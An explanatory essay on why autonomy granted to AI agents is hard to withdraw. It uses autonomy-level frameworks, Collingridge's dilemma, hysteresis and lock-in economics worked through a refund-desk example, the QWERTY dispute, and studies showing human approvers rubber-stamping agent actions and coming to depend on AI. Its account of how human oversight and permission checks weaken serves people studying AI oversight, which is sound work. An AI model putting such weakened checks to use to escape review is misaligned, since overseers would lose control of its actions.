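# Why autonomy given to AI systems is hard to withdraw

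## What does it mean to give an AI system autonomy and to take it back?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, as well as answering questions. A company grants an agent autonomy when it lets the agent take some class of action without a person approving each one. It withdraws that autonomy when people go back to approving or performing the actions the agent had been taking alone. Companies often grant autonomy in small steps, and each step is easier to accept because they believe they can undo it. Withdrawing autonomy is often harder than granting it, mostly because of the people, software and rival companies around the agent rather than the agent itself.

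Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, now offers customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose a large retailer puts such an agent on its support desk. For the first few months, the agent reads each complaint, checks the order and drafts a refund, which a member of staff approves or rejects. Staff reject very few drafts, and the retailer then lets the agent issue refunds without approval. This decision changes what the agent is permitted to do, but not its software or its skill at judging complaints.

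Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their account on this separation of skill from permission. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers can make at any level of capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe such a choice at ExxonMobil, where all six work. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues judged it capable of pursuing that goal through many steps unsupervised, but the company deployed it one level lower, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt downstream data systems.

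Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which, as they use the term, depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Connecting the refund agent to the payment system would raise its agency, while removing the approver would raise its autonomy.

### Five levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back decades to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts recent scales for AI agents by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues' scale measures the user's role, which suits the subject of withdrawal because a company that withdraws autonomy from an agent gives a role back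 to a person. Here are their five levels, each with an example action from the refund desk.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent when needed | A staff member asks the agent to summarise a customer's emails, then handles the refund |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent calculates the amount while the staff member writes to the customer |
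| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks whether a late parcel merits a full or a partial refund, then carries on |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | The agent prepares the whole refund and a staff member approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent off | The agent issues the refund and the staff member sees it in a log |

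The retailer's decision therefore moves its agent from Level 4 to Level 5. A real retailer would probably set the permission by amount, letting the agent pay out $20 on its own but having it send a $500 claim to staff. The agent would then work at two levels at once. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found a similar spread when they applied the levels to 30 prominent products, using public documents rather than tests. On business platforms, people who set up an agent stay closely involved, at Levels 1 and 2, but the agent they deploy often runs at Levels 3 to 5. An incoming email or a change in a database can trigger it without anyone taking part.

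The user has less control at higher levels. At Level 2 the user can take over the work mid-task. At Level 3 the user may be unable to do that and has to ask for changes by message. At Level 5, as Feng and colleagues define it, the user has only an emergency switch that stops everything. A retailer that moves to Level 5 may therefore have removed the approval step its staff would need to return to Level 4.

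Approval can also weaken as a form of oversight while it is still formally required. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of Level 4, because disengaged users approve things carelessly. If the retailer's staff had stopped reading the drafts by the third month, most of the oversight was lost before anyone formally granted the system autonomy, and bringing back the approval button would restore little of it.

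Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request. On a support desk that is strictly the customer, but the table treats a member of staff as the user because staff are the ones with a say over the refund. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent whose refunds are approved by a second agent could count as Level 4 on their scale. Since no person approves those refunds, the retailer has still granted autonomy.

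Other scales would describe the same decision differently. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model has no influence over what the program does next, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. But the retailer's agent would probably have the same rank on their scale before and after the decision, since it can go through the same steps in the same order whether or not a person clicks at the end.

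### Three changes that people call withdrawal

Suppose the retailer now regrets its decision. It could tighten the agent's permissions, so that the agent goes back to drafting refunds and staff go back to approving them. It could remove the agent and have staff handle refunds from start to finish. Or it could replace the supplier of the underlying model with a competitor and let the agent keep issuing refunds alone. Only the first two options return decisions to people, though people may describe all three as withdrawing the AI. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude, Anthropic's model, is an example of the third.

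Confusing the replacement of a model with the withdrawal of autonomy leads to bad inferences. A retailer that swaps models over a weekend has shown that it can do without one supplier, but not that it could run the refund desk with staff. If the swap went smoothly because everything around the agent stayed the same, that is, if anything, a sign that the agent's role has become settled.

Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 products they studied explicitly let customers choose among model providers, which makes it easy to switch suppliers. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop an agent, while four had none despite running autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents or retract the deployment. Where the product supports it, a customer can restrict an agent instead of stopping it. On Breeze, the software company HubSpot's platform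 for building business agents, customers decide when they create an agent whether its actions need approval. Approval is required by default, although agents that start automatically can run without it.

### The right to withdraw and practical reversibility

The retailer's managers have the right to return to the earlier arrangement because they own the desk, pay for the agent, and can order a change to its settings. Zheng and colleagues set out a careful version of this right. Under their scheme, ExxonMobil can move its data agent from supervised action back to giving advice only, without reassessing the agent's capability, and they describe the progression between levels as reversible. This removes an administrative obstacle, but it doesn't settle whether, some years later, the engineers who would have to act on the advice would still have the time and skill to do so.

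Their paper also uses "reversible" in a second sense, to describe single actions. An engineer can undo an agent's change to a code repository, but not a command that an agent has already sent to a chemical plant. A grant of autonomy may not be reversible even when every action taken under it is. The retailer might recover each mistaken refund and still be unable to do without the agent that issues refunds.

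A grant of autonomy is practically reversible if the organisation that made it can withdraw it and would accept the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an October 2026 analysis of how AI could contribute to civilizational catastrophe, discusses this idea for finance, logistics, medicine and other important functions that might come to rely on AI. Switching off the AI would disrupt the function, so an organisation can be technically able to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to keep it running. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the organisation may retain its legal authority and physical access and still find intervention harder and harder because "it lacks a workable alternative". Their test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", which a "nominal right to withdraw it" does not establish.

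Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this outcome is inevitable. Organisations can make interruption less disruptive by retaining human expertise, testing the transition in advance and keeping an independent fallback. Such a fallback is a working way to do the task without the agent's autonomy, with the necessary people and tools ready.

This argument is conceptual and isn't backed by data. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene, including how far important functions depend on the system and whether a fallback exists, but they say the list is not a calibrated index. They also have catastrophes in mind. Their reasoning still seems to apply to something as minor as a refund desk, because it requires only that somebody cannot do without a function and has no other way to perform it.

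Whether a grant of autonomy is reversible in practice depends on how badly the organisation wants to reverse it. A retailer that would never spend a million dollars to stop occasional mistaken refunds might spend it within a week of a large fraud, so a grant that was irreversible in practice can become reversible when the problem is serious enough. A grant's survival also doesn't prove that the company is stuck with it, because the agent may be better at refunds. Lock-in is the narrower case in which an arrangement persists because leaving it is costly, even though the company would not choose it afresh.

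### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is older than AI agents. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

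*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By Collingridge's time the harms were obvious, but the car was very hard to change. He called the early difficulty of foreseeing harms the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of changing the technology the control horn. He attributed the control horn to entrenchment, in which technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many others.

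Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a technology's effects, so he worked on how to keep it under control. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo its effects at little expense. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". He also favoured moving in small steps, an idea that Genus and Stirling trace to the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

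The initial size of a step is a poor guide to its control cost a year later. The retailer seems to have followed Collingridge's advice by moving in small steps, the last of which was a change of settings, a far smaller decision than rebuilding a country's roads. But Genus and Stirling note that Lindblom's small changes could have large cumulative effects. The setting stays as easy to flip as before, while staff, customers and programmers adjust their work to it.

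Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, say that the dilemma, as Collingridge stated it, rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power over a technology. They doubt that these assumptions still fit the way research and industry work. They add that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma when he proposed ways to keep technologies controllable.

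Croy's objection is more practical. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer who cannot predict the mistakes, which might be rare or trivial, cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy thinks most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and points out that people in 1990 could forecast far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car. The refund agent looks more like the electric car. Retailers know from years of running support desks roughly how often refunds go wrong and how customers cheat, so they can make a fair guess at what an agent's errors would cost. They are probably much worse at guessing how their own organisation will have changed by the time they want to withdraw the agent's autonomy.

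Three mechanisms could make it harder to go back in the meantime. First, users come to rely on the agent, and staff who once judged refunds lose the habit or move to other work. Second, other software comes to depend on the agent's permission to issue refunds. For example, a programmer might set the stock system to reorder an item as soon as the agent refunds it. Third, competition discourages withdrawal, because a retailer that brings back a two-day wait for approval may lose customers to one that pays refunds immediately. Software dependence is the closest match to Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. According to Genus and Stirling, he treated competition as a further obstacle because it can narrow the options and weaken the critical judgement of the people with influence over them.

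## Why can reversing a grant cost more than never making it?

A retailer deciding whether to let its agent issue refunds on its own compares what it would gain with what it would lose through mistakes. If it later considers ending the arrangement, it has to make the same comparison and add the cost of going back. That cost can give a company good reason to keep an arrangement it would reject if someone proposed it today.

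### The decision rule

Let *b* be the monthly benefit of the grant, which on a refund desk is mostly saved wages, and let *h* be the harm the retailer expects each month from mistaken and fraudulent refunds. The retailer gains from making the grant if

*h* < *b*

Withdrawal brings in two more quantities. The reversal cost, *R*, is the one-off cost of going back: rehiring and retraining staff, rebuilding their tools and losing output in the meantime. The horizon, *T*, is the number of months ahead that the retailer takes into account. By withdrawing, the retailer avoids a net loss of *h* − *b* in each of those months, and it pays *R* once. Withdrawal therefore pays only if *T* × (*h* − *b*) is greater than *R*, which is the same as

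*h* > *b* + *R*/*T*

In an invented example, the grant brings the retailer a benefit of $100,000 a month and an expected harm of $60,000 a month, and reversing it would cost $1.2 million. The retailer makes the grant because it expects to come out $40,000 ahead each month. Then people who cheat on refunds work out what the agent will believe, and the harm rises to $130,000 a month. The retailer is now losing $30,000 a month. Withdrawing the grant would save $720,000 over the 24-month horizon but cost $1.2 million, so the retailer leaves it in place. Withdrawal would save money overall only if the harm passed $150,000 a month.

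| Monthly harm | Would the retailer make the grant today? | Would it withdraw an existing grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100,000 | Yes | No |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | No | No |
| Above $150,000 | No | Yes |

Suppose the harm rises after the agent has been working alone for a year. By then the retailer has gained $480,000. If it keeps the agent for two more years, it loses $720,000 and ends up $240,000 worse off than if it had never made the grant. If it withdraws the grant instead, it ends up $720,000 worse off than if it had never made it. Never making the grant would have been the best choice, but the retailer can no longer choose that.

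Whether withdrawing autonomy is worthwhile depends a lot on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. If the harm is $130,000 a month, withdrawal pays for itself after 40 months, so a firm that plans five years ahead would withdraw the autonomy. A manager who looks only one year ahead would tolerate harm of up to $200,000 a month.

### Why the reversal cost grows

In the first week after the grant, *R* is close to zero because the people who used to approve refunds are still in their jobs and remember how to do it. As they move to other work or leave, and as other systems come to rely on instant refunds, going back gets more expensive. To illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, suppose *R* grows by $50,000 a month until it reaches $1.2 million after two years. If the harm jumps to $130,000 in month 12, going back costs $600,000 and saves $720,000, so the retailer withdraws the grant. If the same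 jump comes in month 18, going back costs $900,000, which is more than it saves, so the retailer keeps the agent.

A similar shift happened with typewriters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that in the 1890s keyboard layouts were becoming cheaper for manufacturers to change, while typists were becoming more expensive to retrain as more of them learned QWERTY. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. On the refund desk, the agent's settings are like the typewriter and the staff are like the typists.

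In several recent mathematical models, loss of skill alone can make reliance on AI hard to reverse. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and who tend to copy their more successful peers. Skill improves with practice and fades with reliance on AI. If AI becomes more attractive for a while, for example because prices fall, people can keep relying on it after prices return to their old level. In the model of *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), human capacity that has fallen below a threshold does not recover just because people stop using the AI. Someone has to invest in rebuilding it or change the conditions that let it decline. Both models assume that skills erode, so they can show what would follow from erosion but not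 how much erosion there is.

*R* may stop rising once the last experienced approver has left, because there is little skill left to lose. A maintained fallback would keep *R* low throughout.

### Uncertainty makes companies wait

If an agent did $130,000 of harm a month, a retailer without one would not grant it autonomy, but a retailer that already had one would not withdraw the grant. The two companies face the same conditions but behave differently because of their histories. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause.

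Avinash Dixit set out the standard account in 1989, with a model of a firm that must pay to enter a market and again to leave it. Dixit (1992) writes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms do not invest as soon as the price rises above their average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Entry and exit costs explain part of this, as *R* does for the retailer. Uncertainty explains more of it, because a firm that waits can see how things turn out before it pays.

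At the refund desk, uncertainty about future harm can make it better to wait before withdrawing the agent. Suppose the harm has risen to $160,000 a month, which is above the threshold. If the retailer were certain that the harm would stay there, it would withdraw, because keeping the agent for two more years would cost it $1.44 million and going back costs $1.2 million. But suppose that from next month the harm will settle at either $140,000 or $180,000, with equal chances, so the average forecast is still $160,000. By waiting a month, the retailer loses $60,000. If the harm then settles at $140,000, the retailer keeps the agent and loses $920,000 over the remaining 23 months. If it settles at $180,000, the retailer withdraws and pays the $1.2 million. Those two outcomes average $1.06 million. Adding the first month's loss brings the expected cost of waiting to $1.12 million, which is $80,000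 less than withdrawing at once.

Waiting is better because the retailer can still withdraw if the news is bad, and it avoids the reversal cost altogether if the news is good. The wider the spread of possible outcomes, the more waiting is worth, so uncertainty raises the threshold for withdrawal above $150,000. The retailer will usually have some reason to hope for a better month, such as an update the supplier has promised, so it could reasonably put off withdrawal several times in a row.

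This kind of hysteresis doesn't always occur. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) found that a firm whose research has unpredictable results may instead abandon a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A company that is only experimenting with an agent may be closer to Weeds's case than to Dixit's.

### The value of keeping options open

Uncertainty also gives a company a reason to hesitate before making a grant. The classic argument comes from conservation. If a developer builds on wild land and people later find they valued it, nobody can restore it, whereas land left wild can still be built on. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry is a reason to develop land more slowly when its future value is uncertain. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option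 value.

A grant of autonomy is only partly irreversible, so the value of waiting depends on the reversal cost, *R*. Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of causing $25,000 of harm a month and a 20% chance of causing $200,000, which averages to the same $60,000 as before. Suppose also that a three-month trial, in which the agent drafts refunds and staff approve them, would reveal which it is. Skipping the trial gains the retailer an average of $40,000 a month, or $120,000 in all, but carries a 20% chance of having to pay *R*. If *R* is $1.2 million, that risk costs $240,000 on average, so the retailer should run the trial first, even though the expected harm is well below the benefit. If *R* is under $600,000, it should skip the trial.

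This partly justifies companies in moving quickly. If *R* grows by $50,000 a month, it is only $150,000 after three months, so the retailer loses little by granting autonomy at once and correcting any mistake. Waiting mainly protects against harm that takes longer to appear than *R* takes to grow. A trial can miss that sort of harm, because few people will bother to work out how to fool an agent that cannot pay them.

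*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies options theory to companies adopting AI. In its model, a pilot lets a company learn about its own operations while leaving the later decision open. A company that waits keeps its flexibility but builds no capability, and one that deploys immediately cannot recover what it spent. The paper also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every series of decisions contains a real option. For one to exist, the company needs a credible right, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision to make later. A retailer overvalues its right to withdraw if it counts that right as an option but would never pay to use it.

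A company can also count the cost of reversal when it first decides whether to make a grant. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who choose between doing a task and handing it to AI. In the model, people delegate less and are more likely to stay skilled when each task they hand over carries a charge for the long-run value of their own skill. The retailer could likewise charge the refund desk each month for the growth in *R*, multiplied by the chance of ever having to pay it. If that chance is one in five, the charge is $10,000 a month, and the grant still looks worthwhile.

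### Increasing returns and switching costs

So far the benefit of the agent has stayed fixed, but many technologies improve as more people use them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when competing technologies all improve this way, early chance events can determine which one wins, and the winner may not be the best.

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry by Puffert, reproduces one of Arthur's examples. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff would be 19 and B's would be 31, so everyone would do better in the long run if they all chose B. But each adopter chooses alone and takes A because its current payoff is higher, so nobody adopts B and its payoff stays at 4.

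Something similar could happen inside the retailer. Once it has connected one agent to its payment system and has staff who know how to configure it, adding another for the warranty desk costs much less than the first one did. Meanwhile, nobody is improving the old approval process. The agent's advantage therefore grows each time the retailer compares the two, even if a few years of work on the approval process would have produced something better.

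Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, think people often escape from such traps. According to Puffert, they pointed out that an owner of B could foresee the eventual payoff of 31, sell to early adopters below cost and recover the money later. Arthur's example excludes this by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology. At the refund desk, promotion may favor agents, because many companies have a reason to promote them and few have a reason to promote a retailer's own approvers.

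In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) say that a product has switching costs if a buyer will purchase it repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. Sellers often respond with what the paper calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which they attract customers with a low price and then raise it. Under the decision rule, at the original harm of $60,000, the supplier of the refund agent could raise its fee by up to $90,000 a month before the retailer would do better by going back to staff. That limit is the sum of the retailer's original gain of $40,000 and *R*/*T*, which is $50,000.

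Rival suppliers would normally keep the increase well below that limit, because the retailer could change models, but returning the work to people would be no cheaper. Farrell and Klemperer also note that sellers who expect to profit later may compete hard for customers at the start, which gives customers some of that money in advance. They think incompatible products more often weaken competition than strengthen it, though they describe lock-in as "seldom absolute".

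### Harm to outsiders

So far, the rule has counted all the harm as the retailer's own. But when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money, and when it pays a refund to a thief who has taken over someone's account, the account holder may lose it. Suppose the retailer bears only half of the total harm. It will then make the grant if the total is below $200,000 a month and withdraw it only if the total rises above $300,000. If it counted everyone's losses, those limits would be $100,000 and $150,000. The retailer's limit is therefore $100,000 higher than is best for everyone when it makes the grant and $150,000 higher when it considers withdrawal, and the second gap is larger because of the reversal cost.

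*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a version of this problem with many users. Each saves effort by handing work to AI, but as they do so, undetected errors spread and people become worse at spotting them, until the quality of the results falls. Delegating can still make sense for each person, because one careful person cannot repair the shared results.

The reversal cost can also be higher for the company than for society. If the retailer pays a penalty to cancel its contract early, the penalty is part of *R*, but the supplier receives the money, so society loses nothing. Britain's railways had a similar problem with small, antiquated coal wagons. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent. But many of the old wagons belonged to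 collieries, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

### Perhaps the agent is just useful

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it explains much, since companies may keep their agents because the agents do the job well. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) contains a formal version of this objection. In its model, a firm gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after adjusting for risk. Once the AI is cheaper, the firm never goes back to people, even if switching costs nothing.

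With a harm of $60,000 and an *R* of zero, the retailer would be right to keep its agent indefinitely. But this result assumes that the risk-adjusted cost of AI never rises and that the cost of people stays fixed. On a refund desk, the agent's cost can rise because cheats learn how to exploit it or the supplier charges more. Somebody then has to check whether the agent is still worth having, because the objection depends on it.

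A company can test whether it is locked in by asking if it would grant the agent the same autonomy today. If it would, the agent is useful and the reversal cost makes no difference. The company is locked in if it would refuse but keeps the agent anyway, which on the retailer's figures happens between $100,000 and $150,000.

To answer the question fairly, the retailer has to compare the agent with a working desk of trained staff, because that was the alternative when it made the grant. If it compares the agent with the desk it has now, where nobody remembers how to approve a refund, it will count the cost of reversal as a benefit of the agent and answer yes however bad the agent has become. The retailer may also have no recent record of how well people did the job, and would have to estimate that from old figures or run a small desk of approvers for a few weeks.

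A company can be locked in without making a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, counts an outcome as inefficient only if it is "remediable", meaning that a feasible alternative would have been better and people could have known it. By this test, the retailer is right to keep its agent at a harm of $130,000, since going back would cost $480,000 more than it saved. Its original decision was a mistake only if it had reason to expect the cheating. This seems fair if the retailer bears all the harm, but it is much less reassuring if some of the harm falls on customers who had no say in the grant.

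### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard, the best-known example of lock-in, shows how easily people can see lock-in where the evidence is weak. In David's account, touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because trained typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. August Dvorak later patented a layout that was supposedly much faster, but hardly anyone adopted it. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

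Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the worse layout. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, they describe tracking down the Navy report, which measured the two groups of typists differently. It used the Dvorak group's first and last test scores but averaged the QWERTY group's first four and last four. Averaging the early scores alone cut the measured QWERTY improvement by almost half. According to a later researcher, Earle Strong, Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

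Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists practised on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. After that, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also getting extra training. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching would cost more than it gained, but that they never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won in the first place. He cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. If so, history did affect which layout people use, but typists today are in roughly the same position as the retailer at $130,000, with a layout they might not choose if they were starting now and no good reason to change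 it. The argument continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for fixing misconceptions in many people's minds.

Some experimental evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets in 2009 and found none. But their participants chose between products, which is easier than rebuilding a team that has dispersed.

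David's numbers should have raised suspicion even before anyone found the Navy report. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, *R* was tiny compared with the gain, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that employers with large typing pools would have been turning down a return of 2,200 percent a year. Claims that a company is trapped with a bad agent can have the same problem. If the agent is losing the company a lot of money and replacing it would be cheap, the company would probably have replaced it already. Lock-in is more believable when the reversal cost is large compared with the company's own losses, or when most of the harm falls on others.

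## What happens to people who come to rely on an agent?

In the refund example, the reversal cost rose by an assumed $50,000 a month. In a real company, much of the rise would come from the people who work with the agent. They might let it do more as they got used to it, then become unwilling to work without it, and do worse than before once it was gone. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but with different people and tools.

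### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands. In early 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action, but a user could grant it autonomy by switching to full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

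The agent's longest uninterrupted runs grew too. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that barely changed. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits contributed to it. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work explain most of this decline.

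More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions of experience. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step beforehand. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this conclusion some support. But longer runs also give users more time to interrupt, so a higher rate per run doesn't necessarily mean closer attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks.

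Anthropic published no figures on users who cut back, which is the main gap in the data on withdrawal. The 40% average could include many people who tried auto-approval, had a bad experience and returned to approving each action, or equally a group who never went back. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, while cautious users who left early count only in the early figures, so part of the rise may come from a change in who remains. The data also cover only one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where a developer can run the code and see whether it works.

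### Going back to approvals that people don't read

Anthropic has since changed the default, so that from August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two reasons: users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and they had been starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

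Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic benefits commercially from an agent that can run for hours. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code, but that would not easily explain why they got so much worse as the session went on.

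A user can switch back to manual approval with a couple of keystrokes, but as on the refund desk, this restores little oversight if the user approves nearly everything. Careless approval also weakens one of auto mode's safeguards. Claude Code falls back to manual approval when the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to start judging commands just when the agent is having trouble, perhaps after weeks of not judging any.

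### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR in effect paid them to do a randomly chosen half without AI.

In a study comparing work with and without AI, METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and other people declined to take part at all.

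METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in its previous experiment to $50, so some of the reluctance to work without AI may have been about money. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Doing such a task by hand would have paid about $1,000 at the new rate and $3,000 at the old one, which might have changed the developer's decision. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but it can't separate their effect from that of the pay cut.

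Whether the developers were right to be reluctant to work without AI is unclear. METR's first experiment, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new one, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect. METR believes the true gains are larger, because the developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If so, their reluctance was mostly reasonable. But METR also warns that developers' estimates of their own speed can be unreliable, so some of them may have been reluctant out of habit.

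METR's rule was stricter than most withdrawals of autonomy would be. It banned AI completely for the chosen tasks, whereas a company that restored approvals would still let its developers use the agent, so their reluctance could be much weaker. METR's participants were also volunteers working on projects of their own choosing, while a company can order its staff to comply. Even so, some military users resisted when the Pentagon ordered them to stop using Claude.

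### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Developers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT involuntarily at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority banned it over privacy concerns and OpenAI disabled it there. Access returned on April 28. Economists used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing the public activity of developers in Italy and nearby countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

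Three papers studied the ban and give different answers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate within weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it a year later with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for much longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended.

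| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | About a week | Four workdays | Eight weeks, four of them after access returned |
| Overall effect | Software releases fell by about 50% for two business days | No significant change in output, but developers closed fewer reported issues | Output fell by 6.4% during the ban |
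| Effect by experience | Larger for older accounts and for those with few followers | Newer users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days | Output of the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%, with no significant change for others |
| Recovery | Back to normal after two business days | Newer users' gain shrank after two days | Complete overall, but incomplete for the newest users |

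The 50% drop is small in absolute terms. Only about 2.4% of the developers in the sample published a release (a finished version of a program that other people can download) on a given day, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

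The two later papers disagree about how losing ChatGPT affected beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave inexperienced developers faulty code that took them a long time to fix, so they did better for a while without it. Bonabi and colleagues think novices had come to rely on ChatGPT and lacked the expertise to keep up their output alone. Both could be right if losing the tool helped for a few days and hurt later, but Bonabi and colleagues' largest weekly drop across all Italian developers, about 8%, came in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. The papers also define experience differently and count different activities, and it isn't clear which result to believe.

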